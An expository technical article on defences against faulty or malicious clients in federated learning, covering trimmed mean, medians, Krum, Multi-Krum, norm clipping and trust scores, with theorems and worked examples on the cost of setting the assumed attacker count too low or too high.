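# Preset thresholds and adaptive trust scores for excluding anomalous clients in federated learning

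## How a server combines client updates and where thresholds enter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, for example on phones or in hospitals. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back a client update, the resulting change to the model. The server combines the updates into a new model and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with the text and photographs on people's phones in mind.

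The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly check how a client arrived at its update. A phone with a faulty sensor and an attacker trying to damage the model both return a list of numbers in the same format as every other client. Many defences therefore screen the updates. Some use a preset threshold, a cut-off that the server's operator fixes before training, such as the number of updates to discard in each round. Others give each client a trust score and weight its update according to that score. Both kinds can also penalise a benign client, one that follows the protocol on its real data, because its data are unusual.

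### One round of federated averaging

Let K be the number of clients in the system and n the number that take part in round t. The round has four steps.

1. The server draws the n clients at random and sends them the current model wₜ, a vector of d parameters.
2. Client i, which holds mᵢ training examples, makes a few passes over them in small batches. After each batch it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. It ends with its own model wᵢ.
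3. The client sends the update xᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ.
4. The server computes wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) xᵢ, where m is the total number of examples that the n clients hold.

In the original algorithm, the clients send wᵢ itself, which leads to the same new model. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives ten million or more clients as a realistic K for phones, with 100 to 1,000 in each round, so most clients rarely take part.

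The defences change step 4 by replacing the weighted average with another aggregation rule, a function that turns the n updates into one. Most of the rules below also ignore the dataset sizes mᵢ and treat all clients alike.

### Why benign updates differ

Benign clients' updates differ more than they would if the training examples had been assigned to clients at random. McMahan and colleagues point out that one user's data will not represent the population, and that some users produce far more data than others. The field calls this heterogeneity, and theorems usually bound it with a single number, G². *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) requires that, whatever the current model, the squared distance between a benign client's gradient (the direction and steepness of the change in its error) and the average benign gradient is at most G² on average over the benign clients.

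Most simulations create heterogeneity by splitting an ordinary labelled dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew a separate mix of classes for each of 100 clients and gave each client 500 images in those proportions. The mixes become more alike as the parameter α grows, and as α approaches zero, each client holds images of only one class. In the most skewed setting, plain averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy, and a change to the server's update step raised it to 76.9%. No client in this experiment misbehaved, so a poor result at small α does not prove that an attack succeeded.

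The same value of α can produce different data splits in different papers. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) divides each class among the clients instead of drawing a class mix for each client, so the clients also end up with different amounts of data. The formulas also scale α differently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the parameter α, while Hsu and colleagues spread α over the classes, so with ten classes each gets α/10. *Rethinking LoRA* calls α = 0.5 severe, and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) also uses that value. With α = 0.5 and ten classes, two random draws from one client's mix share a label 25% of the time under the *Rethinking LoRA* formula and 70% of the time under Hsu's, compared with 10% if the clients were identical.

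### Faults, poisoned data, arbitrary updates and backdoors

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) sorts bad updates by the access an attacker needs. Faults such as a failed sensor or a bug in cheap hardware require no access. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, either once at the start or in each round in response to the current model, but the client still trains as instructed. In update poisoning, the client skips the training procedure and can send any vector.

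A client that may send anything is usually called a Byzantine client, a term from research on fault-tolerant computing. Pillutla and colleagues reserve the word for clients that also break the protocol of secure aggregation, the cryptography that lets the server learn only the combined update. Theorems normally assume the worst case, in which Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, and cooperate with one another. The term covers accidental failures as well as malicious ones. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, along with software bugs and attackers. On that reading, a client with unusual but genuine data counts as Byzantine, although in federated learning it may hold the data the model lacks.

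A backdoor makes the model fail only on a chosen sub-task, whereas an untargeted attack lowers its overall performance, which the operator can notice. Sun and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds but all other cars correctly. To plant a backdoor in a single round, an attacker trains the desired model w* and multiplies the difference w* − wₜ by a boost factor that cancels the averaging. With 30 equally weighted clients, the factor is 30, which makes the update conspicuously long.

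### The standard rules and their constants

Below, f is the true number of Byzantine clients among the n clients, and f̂ is the number the operator sets the rule to tolerate. The operator usually does not know f.

The plain mean, F = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ, has no constant to set and doesn't protect against malicious updates. An attacker who knows the other updates can make the result any vector U by sending nU minus their sum. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the preprint of their conference paper, that the same attack works on every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights.

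Two replacements work on one parameter at a time, and both come in their standard form from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Write xᵢ[k] for the k-th coordinate of client i's update. The coordinate-wise median is

F[k] = median of x₁[k], …, xₙ[k].

It has no constant. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values, removes the largest and the smallest fraction β, and averages the rest:

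F[k] = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) × the sum of the values that remain.

The operator chooses β, between 0 and ½, which sets the number of values trimmed at each end, f̂ = βn. With n = 20 and β = 0.1, the rule drops the two highest and two lowest values of each coordinate and averages the other sixteen. A client can therefore lose some coordinates of its update and keep others. The rule trims in every round, with or without an attacker. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) notes that the rule's error guarantee holds only if the number trimmed at each end is at least the number of attackers.

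The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

F = the z that minimises Σᵢ ‖z − xᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. With squared distances the answer would be the mean again. Without the square, a remote update pulls on the result no harder than a near one. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, were early to turn this old statistical tool against Byzantine clients. Their server first averages the updates in batches and then takes the geometric median of the batch means. The operator must choose the number of batches, and since one Byzantine client can spoil a whole batch, that number has to exceed 2f; the paper assumes that the server knows an upper limit on f. Pillutla and colleagues drop the batches and need no estimate of f.

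No general formula gives the geometric median, so servers approximate it with Weiszfeld's 1937 procedure, which *FedReFT* (2025) describes. The server starts from a guess v, weights each update xᵢ by 1/‖v − xᵢ‖, takes the weighted average as the new v, and repeats. The operator sets only two constants for this calculation, a small ε that prevents division by zero and the number of repetitions, which *FedSECA* (2024) sets to three.

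Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks a single client's update and discards all the others. Each update gets a score,

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f̂ − 2 other updates nearest to xᵢ,

and the update with the lowest score wins. The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the score ran over all the updates, two Byzantine clients could cooperate: one would send a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole group away, and the other would send that centre and win. The constant is f̂. It sets the length of the neighbour list, and the proof requires 2f̂ + 2 < n. With n = 30 the largest permitted f̂ is 13, and the score then covers only 15 neighbours.

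Multi-Krum recovers some of the discarded information by averaging m updates. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum m times, removing the winner each time. They also mentioned a version that needs less computation, which scores the updates once and averages the m with the lowest scores, but they left its proof open. Nine years later, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied a proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with bounds on the version's robustness coefficient κ, the worst-case squared error divided by the spread of the benign updates. Their score counts one more neighbour than the original. With Multi-Krum, the operator sets two constants, f̂ and m. The rule is the same as Krum when m = 1, and it discards exactly f̂ updates per round when m = n − f̂, the value at which the upper bound on κ is lowest.

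Norm clipping limits the length of an update and ignores its direction. Each xᵢ becomes

xᵢ / max(1, ‖xᵢ‖/M),

so that updates shorter than M pass unchanged and longer ones shrink to length M. The step comes from differentially private training, which clips updates and adds noise to hide any one person's contribution, and *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) examined whether it would also hinder backdoors. Sun and colleagues then studied it as a defence in its own right. A server could instead drop every update longer than M, but they assume an attacker who knows M and stays below it, and against that attacker dropping and shrinking come to the same thing.

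The operator chooses M, but Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing it. On their handwriting data, where 90% of benign updates had a length below 2 in most rounds, M = 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss in model performance, while M = 5 did not stop it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that M = 10 was low enough to cut the backdoor's success from 90% to 26% on a set of small photographs. A suitable M therefore depends on the dataset and the model, and an operator who cannot examine benign updates separately has little basis for choosing it.

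### False exclusion and missed attack

Any cut-off can fail in two ways. A false exclusion removes a benign client's update or reduces its weight to almost zero. A missed attack lets a harmful update through at or near full weight. An invented example shows how adjusting the constants can reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other. Seven clients each send one number. Five send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A sixth, benign but with unusual data, sends 3.0, and the seventh, which is Byzantine, sends 20. The average of the six benign updates is 1.33.

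| Rule and setting | Result | Benign client at 3.0 | Byzantine client at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | full weight | full weight |
| Median (coordinate-wise or geometric) | 1.10 | value not used | value not used |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 1.44 | kept | removed |
| Trimmed mean, two values cut at each end | 1.10 | removed | removed |
| Krum, f̂ = 1 | 1.00 | removed | removed |
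| Multi-Krum, f̂ = 1, m = 6 | 1.33 | kept | removed |
| Multi-Krum, f̂ = 2, m = 5 | 1.00 | removed | removed |
| Norm clipping, M = 2 | 1.29 | cut to 2 | cut to 2 |
| Norm clipping, M = 10 | 2.57 | kept | cut to 10 |

Multi-Krum with the correct count recovers the benign average exactly, but raising f̂ by one excludes the unusual client. Even with the correct count, Multi-Krum can fail if the Byzantine client sends 2.0 instead of 20. With f̂ = 1 and m = 6, it removes the benign value 3.0, which is now the most isolated, and keeps the attacker's. The same round then has both a false exclusion and a missed attack. Allouah and colleagues describe this confusion between a Byzantine gradient and that of an honest client with outlying data as the central difficulty of heterogeneous settings. The original analyses of Krum and of the trimmed mean avoid it by assuming that all benign data come from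 one distribution.

Even if the operator knows what share of all clients is Byzantine, the number of Byzantine clients varies from round to round because clients are selected at random, as Sun and colleagues note. If 10% of a large population is Byzantine and each round has 30 clients, the expected number is three. An f̂ fixed at three is then too low in about 35% of rounds and too high in about 41%.

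Researchers usually judge a defence by the final model's accuracy on a common test set, which can hide false exclusion. Hsu and colleagues, for instance, test on 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes. A rule might keep excluding the few clients whose pictures of one class look different. If such pictures make up a tenth of that class in the test set and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. If the test set contains no such pictures, overall accuracy does not drop at all. Other benign clients with similar data can also make up for the excluded ones, so that the model stays accurate despite the false exclusions. To detect the error, an experimenter has to count the benign updates that the rule removes, or measure accuracy separately on each client's own data. Overall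 accuracy misses backdoors for the same reason, so studies of them also report the backdoor's success rate.

### How a trust score differs from a cut-off

A trust score sᵢ is a number that the server computes for each client and uses as a weight, so that the combined update is Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ. A cut-off on whole updates is the special case in which every sᵢ is 0 or 1. Graded scores permit soft exclusion, in which a somewhat suspicious client keeps part of its influence. Weiszfeld's procedure for the geometric median already produces graded weights, but only from the positions of the updates in the current round. A trust score may also include evidence from earlier rounds, in which case it is called a reputation. The server may also judge each update against a reference from outside the group of clients, such as a root dataset, which is a small clean dataset on the server. Trust scores have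 their own constants, such as the speed at which old evidence fades and the score below which a client counts for nothing. A benign client with unusual data can still end up with a weight close to zero.

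## Theorems on setting the adversary count too low or too high

Suppose eight benign clients send the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, which average 1.25. The operator expects up to two attackers and so sets f̂ = 2 in the trimmed mean. The rule drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the remaining four, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, to get 1.025. This is below the benign clients' true average because the rule cut the client at 3.0, even though it was not an attacker.

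Suppose the operator sets f̂ = 1 and two attackers join, each sending 100. The rule removes 0.8 and one of the 100s. The other 100 stays, and the eight remaining values average 13.65. If the attackers each sent 1,000 instead, the average would be 126.15.

| f̂ | No attackers (target 1.25) | Two attackers at 100 (target 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 1.250 | 21.000 |
| 1 | 1.033 | 13.650 |
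| 2 | 1.025 | 1.383 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.075 |

When f̂ is too low, the error grows with the values the attackers send, whereas when f̂ is too high, the error has a bound that depends on how much the benign values differ. The theorems below state both results precisely, first for one aggregation and then for a whole training run.

### (f, κ)-robustness

Most recent theorems measure a rule's error with a criterion that Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let f be less than n/2. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible list of n updates and every set S of n − f of them,

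‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/(n − f)) Σ_{i in S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. The left side is the squared error if S happens to be the benign group. The right side is κ times the spread of that group, meaning the average squared distance of its members from their own average. The condition has to hold for every S because the server does not know which clients are benign.

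In the example, the spread of the eight benign values is 0.45. With f̂ = 2 and no attackers, the squared error is 0.11 times the spread. With f̂ = 1 and two attackers at 100, it is about 342 times the spread. If the two attackers are at 1,000 instead, it is about 34,700 times the spread.

If all the updates in S are identical, their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly the value they share. Several proofs below use this fact.

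A rule that satisfies the condition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so a published κ is only an upper bound on the worst case. Bareilles and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining κ as the largest ratio of squared error to spread that any input can produce.

An earlier criterion, in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), capped the error at a constant times the Byzantine fraction times the benign spread. Without Byzantine clients, the cap would be zero, so a rule would have to return the exact average. No fixed rule can do this and also resist attackers, because the only function that returns the exact average of every attack-free input is the plain mean. The operator would have to supply the true Byzantine fraction to the rule.

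### When f̂ is below the true number

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed a rule built to tolerate f̂ Byzantine clients in a system that contains f of them. They found that earlier theory covered only a few special cases, mainly f̂ = f and f = 0.

Their first theorem concerns f̂ < f. They prove that a rule can be robust to f̂ Byzantine clients yet have no finite κ for any larger number. Their example is the trimmed mean. Suppose the n − f benign clients all send 0 and the f attackers all send 1. Trimming removes only f̂ of the ones, so the output is (f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂). The benign spread is zero, so no finite κ can bound this error. With n = 16, f = 4 and f̂ = 3, the output is 0.1, and the attackers can make it as large as they like by sending a larger number than 1.

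The damage can also accumulate over rounds, even without heterogeneity among the benign clients. In a second construction, the model has one parameter w and every benign client has the same error function, w²/2, so their training moves w towards 0. In round t, each attacker reports a model n times as large as the benign clients' model, plus t. If f̂ is below f, even by one, at least one of these reports survives the trimming, and the new w is at least t(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂). With the same numbers as before, this bound is t/10, which grows without limit.

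Both results show that failure is possible for one rule under one attack, not that every rule diverges as soon as f̂ is one too low. An attack whose reports keep growing would be easy to notice, but it works when trimming is the only defense. Chen and colleagues conclude that the operator should always ensure f̂ ≥ f.

Random client selection makes the adversary count harder to set. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of random selection whose convergence result requires the tolerated share of attackers in each round to exceed their share of the whole population. Under that analysis, even an operator who knows the population share exactly has to set the tolerated share higher.

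*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), on a method for sorting examples into several classes, has the same requirement for its trimming level and lists adapting to an unknown fraction of adversaries as an open problem.

### When f̂ is above the true number

For f ≤ f̂ < n/2, Chen and colleagues prove three things.

1. A rule that is robust to f̂ Byzantine clients with coefficient κ is robust to any smaller number with the same κ.
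2. Its coefficient for f Byzantine clients cannot be smaller than f̂/(n − f − f̂).
3. Some rule achieves a coefficient of at most 84 times that lower limit.

The proof of the first part uses the fact that a benign group of n − f clients contains many subgroups of n − f̂ clients. The guarantee holds for each subgroup, and averaging over all of them extends it to the whole group, so an overestimate cannot produce an unlimited error.

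It does have a cost, which the second part sets out. The table gives the lower limit on κ for 16 clients.

| f̂ | f = 0 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | f̂ too low |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

With four real attackers, raising f̂ from 4 to 7 multiplies the limit by 2.8. A limit of 1.40 means the result can miss the benign average by about 1.2 times the typical distance of a benign update from that average. Each increase of one in f̂ raises the limit by more than the previous increase did, because the numerator grows while the denominator shrinks.

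### Why the server cannot tell the two situations apart

The lower limit follows from two situations in which the server receives the same updates. In an example with n = 16 and f̂ = 4, twelve clients send 0 and four send 1 in both situations.

In one situation, the four clients at 1 are attackers. The twelve benign clients are all at 0, so their spread is zero and any rule that tolerates four Byzantine clients must return 0.

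In the other situation, nobody is attacking, and the four clients at 1 are benign but have different data. They might be hospitals that treat a different group of patients. The server receives the same sixteen numbers, so the rule returns 0 again. The benign average is now 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625. The benign spread is 0.1875, so the ratio of error to spread is one third, as in the table.

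The attackers can also be among the clients at 0. If four of those twelve clients are Byzantine, the benign group consists of eight clients at 0 and four at 1. Its average is one third, and the ratio of squared error to spread rises to 0.5. In general, with f̂ benign clients at 1 and n − f − f̂ at 0, the benign average is f̂/(n − f) and the spread is f̂(n − f − f̂)/(n − f)². The squared error is f̂²/(n − f)², so the ratio is f̂/(n − f − f̂).

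This happens even if no attacker sends anything harmful. The four unusual clients lose all their influence because the rule must be able to discard four attackers whose updates would look the same. A more refined formula for combining the sixteen numbers would not help, because the argument applies to every rule that tolerates f̂ Byzantine clients and uses only the updates it receives.

The loss is complete when the unusual clients all agree with one another, the remaining clients do too, and the unusual group has at most f̂ members. If five clients send 1 and eleven send 0, a rule with f̂ = 4 no longer has to return 0. In the eight-value example, with n = 8, f̂ = 2 and no attackers, the ratio is 0.11, below the limit of 0.33. If two clients had sent 3.0 and the other six 1.0, the trimmed mean would have returned 1.0 instead of the full mean of 1.5, and the ratio would have reached the limit.

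### The case without attackers

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) had already examined the case without attackers (f = 0), which earlier theory had barely covered. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, they proved that the worst-case aggregation error in this case increases with the number of Byzantine clients that the aggregation rule can tolerate.

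For the trimmed mean, the coefficient that Chen and colleagues list from this work is f̂/(n − f̂), which equals the lower limit. The worst case is therefore known exactly, without the gap of 84 that remains in the general theorem. With 16 clients and f̂ = 4, the largest possible squared error is one third of the benign spread. At f̂ = 7, it rises to 0.78 of the benign spread, and the trimmed mean is identical to the coordinate-wise median because it averages only the two middle values of each coordinate. The coefficient is zero only at f̂ = 0, where the trimmed mean is the plain mean.

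Yang and colleagues also derived lower bounds for gradient descent, in which each client computes one gradient per round. The bounds cover general non-convex error functions and those that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient is small only where the error is close to its minimum. In both classes, tolerating more Byzantine clients worsens the worst case. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to any f up to f̂ and to several local training steps per round.

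### From one aggregation to a whole training run

In training, the relevant quantity is the gradient of the benign clients' average error. If it is zero, no small change to the model improves that average. Chen and colleagues prove that for every rule that tolerates f̂ Byzantine clients, there are error functions for which the squared length of this gradient, averaged over the rounds, does not fall below

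f̂G² / (n − f − f̂)

in the long run, unless the model never moves at all. This is the lower limit on κ multiplied by the heterogeneity bound G².

The construction applies the two situations to training. The best value of the single parameter w is −1 for f̂ benign clients and 0 for all the others. The Byzantine clients follow the protocol as if they were benign. In every round, n − f̂ updates are identical, so the rule has to match them exactly, and with a suitably small step size the model settles at 0. The best value for the benign clients as a group is −f̂/(n − f). With 16 clients, f̂ = 4 and no attackers, that value is −0.25, but the model still settles at 0 because the four unusual clients have no effect on it.

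In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the error into an optimisation part, which shrinks as clients compute more gradients, and a Byzantine part, which remains however many rounds are run. Their faster algorithms shrink the optimisation part sooner. The bound on the Byzantine part grows with G and with the square root of δ, the operator's estimate of the Byzantine fraction, which they assume is no lower than the true fraction.

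If all benign clients have the same gradients (G = 0), the persistent part vanishes even when f̂ is too high. With small datasets, however, clients' gradients differ by chance even when their data come from the same distribution. Yin and colleagues showed that the unavoidable extra error in this statistical setting is proportional to the Byzantine fraction. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, the extra error also depends on how much data each client holds. Spreading a fixed amount of data over more clients can therefore make robustness harder, because each client has a smaller sample.

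Chen and colleagues also give an upper bound of 90κG² on the average squared gradient after many rounds. With the factor of 84 for the best rule, this is 7,560 times the lower bound. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, gives a much smaller bound of 4κG² for plain gradient descent with f̂ = f. The theorems establish how the error scales with f̂, n and G², but the constants are far too loose to predict a particular system's error.

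### How close the standard rules come to the limit

When the count is exact (f̂ = f), the lower bound on κ becomes f/(n − 2f), which approaches zero as the Byzantine share of clients shrinks. The trimmed mean's coefficient also shrinks, but Krum's does not, because Krum returns a single update, which can be a poor estimate of the benign average even if nearly all clients are benign.

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing as a remedy. It is a step that the server carries out before it applies an ordinary rule:

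1. For each update xᵢ, the server finds the n − f̂ updates nearest to it, counting xᵢ itself.
2. It replaces xᵢ with their average, yᵢ.
3. It applies Krum, the trimmed mean or another rule to y₁, …, yₙ.

The averaging pulls the benign updates closer together without moving their centre far, which makes the centre easier to estimate. If the original rule has coefficient κ, combining it with the averaging gives a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which shrinks in proportion to f/n. Chen and colleagues extended the result to f̂ > f, where the bound is 12f̂(κ + 1)/(n − f), and used Krum with mixing as the rule that comes within a factor of 84 of the limit.

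Under these formulas, mixing improves the guarantee only when attackers are few. With 100 clients and one attacker, it lowers Krum's guaranteed coefficient from 6.06 to 0.57. With ten attackers, it raises the coefficient from 6.75 to 6.89, a slightly worse guarantee. Actual performance may still improve, since both numbers are upper bounds.

Mixing does not restore an unusual client's influence either. With f̂ = 2, mixing the eight values at the start moves the client at 3.0 to 1.38 and all the others to between 0.96 and 1.04. The trimmed mean is then between 0.98 and 1.03, depending on how the server breaks ties between equally near neighbours. Without mixing, the trimmed mean is 1.025, and the benign average is 1.25.

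Bareilles and colleagues, who supplied the proof for Multi-Krum, also tightened Krum's bounds. The upper bound falls only slightly, from 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) to about 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f). For even n, the lower bound rises from f/(n − 2f) to (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2), so with f fixed it approaches 1 rather than 0 as n grows. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, the lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. The table gives the values of these formulas for 16 clients, four of them Byzantine, with f̂ = 4.

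| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Krum | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 12 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing | 0.5 | 26.7 |

The inputs behind the two new lower bounds show how these rules fail even when f̂ is correct. In the Krum example, seven clients send 1 and nine send 0, and Krum returns 0. If the four attackers are among the nine, then seven benign clients sent 1 and only five sent 0, so Krum has returned the value sent by the benign minority. In the Multi-Krum example, four benign clients send −1, eight benign clients send 0, and the four attackers send a number just below 1. The attackers' values are slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, so Multi-Krum averages them with the zeros and excludes the benign clients at −1. It returns about 0.33, while the benign average is −0.33. A single round therefore contains four false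 exclusions and four missed attacks.

The bounds show that Multi-Krum's guarantee is never weaker than Krum's, but they do not prove that its worst case is better at these settings, because the ranges for the two rules overlap. When attackers are a very small share of the clients, Multi-Krum's upper bound starts to improve on Krum's only once m, the number of updates it averages, exceeds about 17% of n.

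### A lower breakdown point when clients differ

The training results so far assume a single G² that holds for every model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression, which fits a linear formula by minimising squared errors. In one example, two benign clients hold one data point each and the model has a single parameter θ. The first client's gradient is θ and the second's is always 0. The average squared distance from their mean gradient is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

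They replace G² with G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the average benign gradient at the current model. Disagreement can then be larger when the model is far from its optimum, and B limits how fast it grows with ‖g‖. At the optimum, g is zero, so only G² remains.

This change lowers the breakdown point, the share of Byzantine clients at which no algorithm can guarantee anything. The breakdown point is one half without B and 1/(2 + B²) with it, which gives one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2. With 16 clients, the most attackers any algorithm can withstand falls from seven without B to five for B = 1 and two for B = 2.

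The error also grows before the breakdown point. It is at least proportional to

fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

With n = 16 and f = 4, the factor in front of G² is 0.5 for B = 0 and 1.0 for B = 1, and its denominator reaches zero at B² = 2.

The proof again uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart. The best model is z for the first f clients and 0 for the last f. It is also 0 for the n − 2f clients in the middle, but their error functions are nearly flat, so they have little influence on which model is best overall. The first group is Byzantine in one situation and the last group is in the other, so every model is bad for the benign clients in at least one situation. Once the Byzantine share reaches 1/(2 + B²), the middle clients' functions can be arbitrarily flat and z arbitrarily far from 0, so the error is unbounded.

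The theorem's limit holds even if the operator knows f exactly and keeps records from earlier rounds. If the Byzantine clients consistently behave like benign clients with their own data, every client sends the same messages in both situations in every round, so the operator can't use the history to tell the situations apart. Only information from outside the group, such as a root dataset, could distinguish them.

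The size of B depends on the learning problem. One sufficient value can be calculated from the ratio of the steepest curvature of any client's error function to the μ of the average error function, which is small when the average error can be nearly flat away from its minimum. If this ratio is ten, B² = 19 suffices, and the breakdown point for that value would be below 5%. The true B may be much smaller. Still, an operator cannot assume that every f̂ below n/2 offers protection just because the formula of the aggregation rule permits it.

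### Worst cases and ordinary training

The lower bounds rely on n − f̂ clients agreeing perfectly and a second group agreeing perfectly on something else, an arrangement that ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly. Benign updates normally scatter, so an overestimate may do much less harm than the bound allows. The theorems don't establish how often a damaging arrangement occurs. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, covered below, the results do change in the predicted direction as f̂ and the heterogeneity grow.

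Training can also succeed where the theory offers no guarantee. *Robust Distributed Learning* includes a regression experiment with seven benign clients, each holding a single data point, and three Byzantine clients that use four different attacks. The trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing worked against these attacks, although the older theory, which needs a uniform G², could not explain why. In other experiments in the paper, G² could be so large that the error bound was uninformative even if the assumption held. Allouah and colleagues call the earlier guarantees "extremely conservative".

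The all-knowing attacker that the theorems assume is also extreme, since many real attackers might only be able to alter their training data. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that arbitrary Byzantine behaviour can damage performance on new data more than data poisoning can. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) derives error bounds for the plain mean and for robust rules when attackers only falsify the labels of their training examples. It finds that the plain mean can be more robust when the data are heterogeneous. Against that attack, a rule with a large f̂ may lose accuracy by providing unnecessary protection.

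In another respect, the theorems can understate the harm of a wrong setting, because they measure error in estimating the benign average. This error can be small even if one client loses all its influence. With 100 clients, f̂ = 1 and no attackers, the lower limit on κ is only about 0.01, yet it comes from a case in which 99 clients agree and the rule completely ignores the update from the other benign client.

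## Theorems on rules that need no adversary count

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not require f̂, but both always guard against the largest possible Byzantine minority. The coordinate-wise median is the trimmed mean at its highest permitted f̂, so choosing it is equivalent to choosing the most cautious f̂.

### What the medians cost without an attack

Suppose all 15 clients are benign. Eight send 0 and seven send 1, so the average is 0.47, but both medians return 0. The squared error is 0.875 times the benign spread, which equals the lower limit f̂/(n − f − f̂) for f̂ = 7 and f = 0. If a majority of one still sends 0, the ratio gets closer to 1 as the number of clients grows.

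Without attackers, the ratio cannot exceed 1. The distance from the geometric median to the mean is at most the average distance from the geometric median to the updates. Because the geometric median minimises the average distance to the updates, this average is no larger than the average distance from the mean to the updates, which is at most the square root of the spread. The same argument covers the coordinate-wise median when applied to one coordinate at a time.

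Published constants are looser. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists an upper bound on κ of 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² for both medians. This bound is 4 without attackers and 9 with four attackers among 16 clients. In the second case, the trimmed mean with the correct attacker count has an upper bound of 4.5.

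### Searching over corruption levels

Statisticians face the same problem when part of a dataset is corrupt and nobody knows how much. Many robust estimators take an assumed upper limit β on the corrupted fraction. They guarantee an error of at most e(β) if the true fraction, δ, is no higher than β, and guarantee nothing otherwise. Since e(β) grows with β, a cautious choice costs accuracy. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, convert any such estimator into one that needs no β:

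1. List possible levels, starting with the highest that the estimator can survive and dividing by a constant such as 1.1 each time.
2. Run the estimator once for each level to get an estimate x_β.
3. Draw a ball of radius e(β) around each x_β.
4. Start at the highest level and move down for as long as all the balls so far have a point in common. Return any point in the last common region.

The guarantee holds at every level at or above δ, so each of those balls contains the true value. The balls therefore share a point, and the search reaches δ or lower. The returned point and the true value then both lie in the ball for δ, so they are at most 2e(δ) apart. Not knowing δ thus doubles the error bound, with a small addition for the gaps between levels. Jain and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor. They also give a version that is easier to compute because it only compares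 distances between pairs of estimates, but its factor is three.

A server with few clients can try every possible f̂. In the earlier example, eight benign clients have an average of 1.25 and two attackers each send 100. Allouah and colleagues proved that κ is at most 6r(1 + r) for the trimmed mean, where r = f̂/(n − 2f̂). The guaranteed error is then √(κV), where V is an upper limit on the benign spread, set here to the true spread of 0.45.

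| f̂ | Trimmed mean | Guaranteed error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 4.02 | −2.97 to 5.07 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.88 | −0.81 to 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 0.29 to 2.48 |
| 1 | 13.65 | 0.62 | 13.03 to 14.27 |

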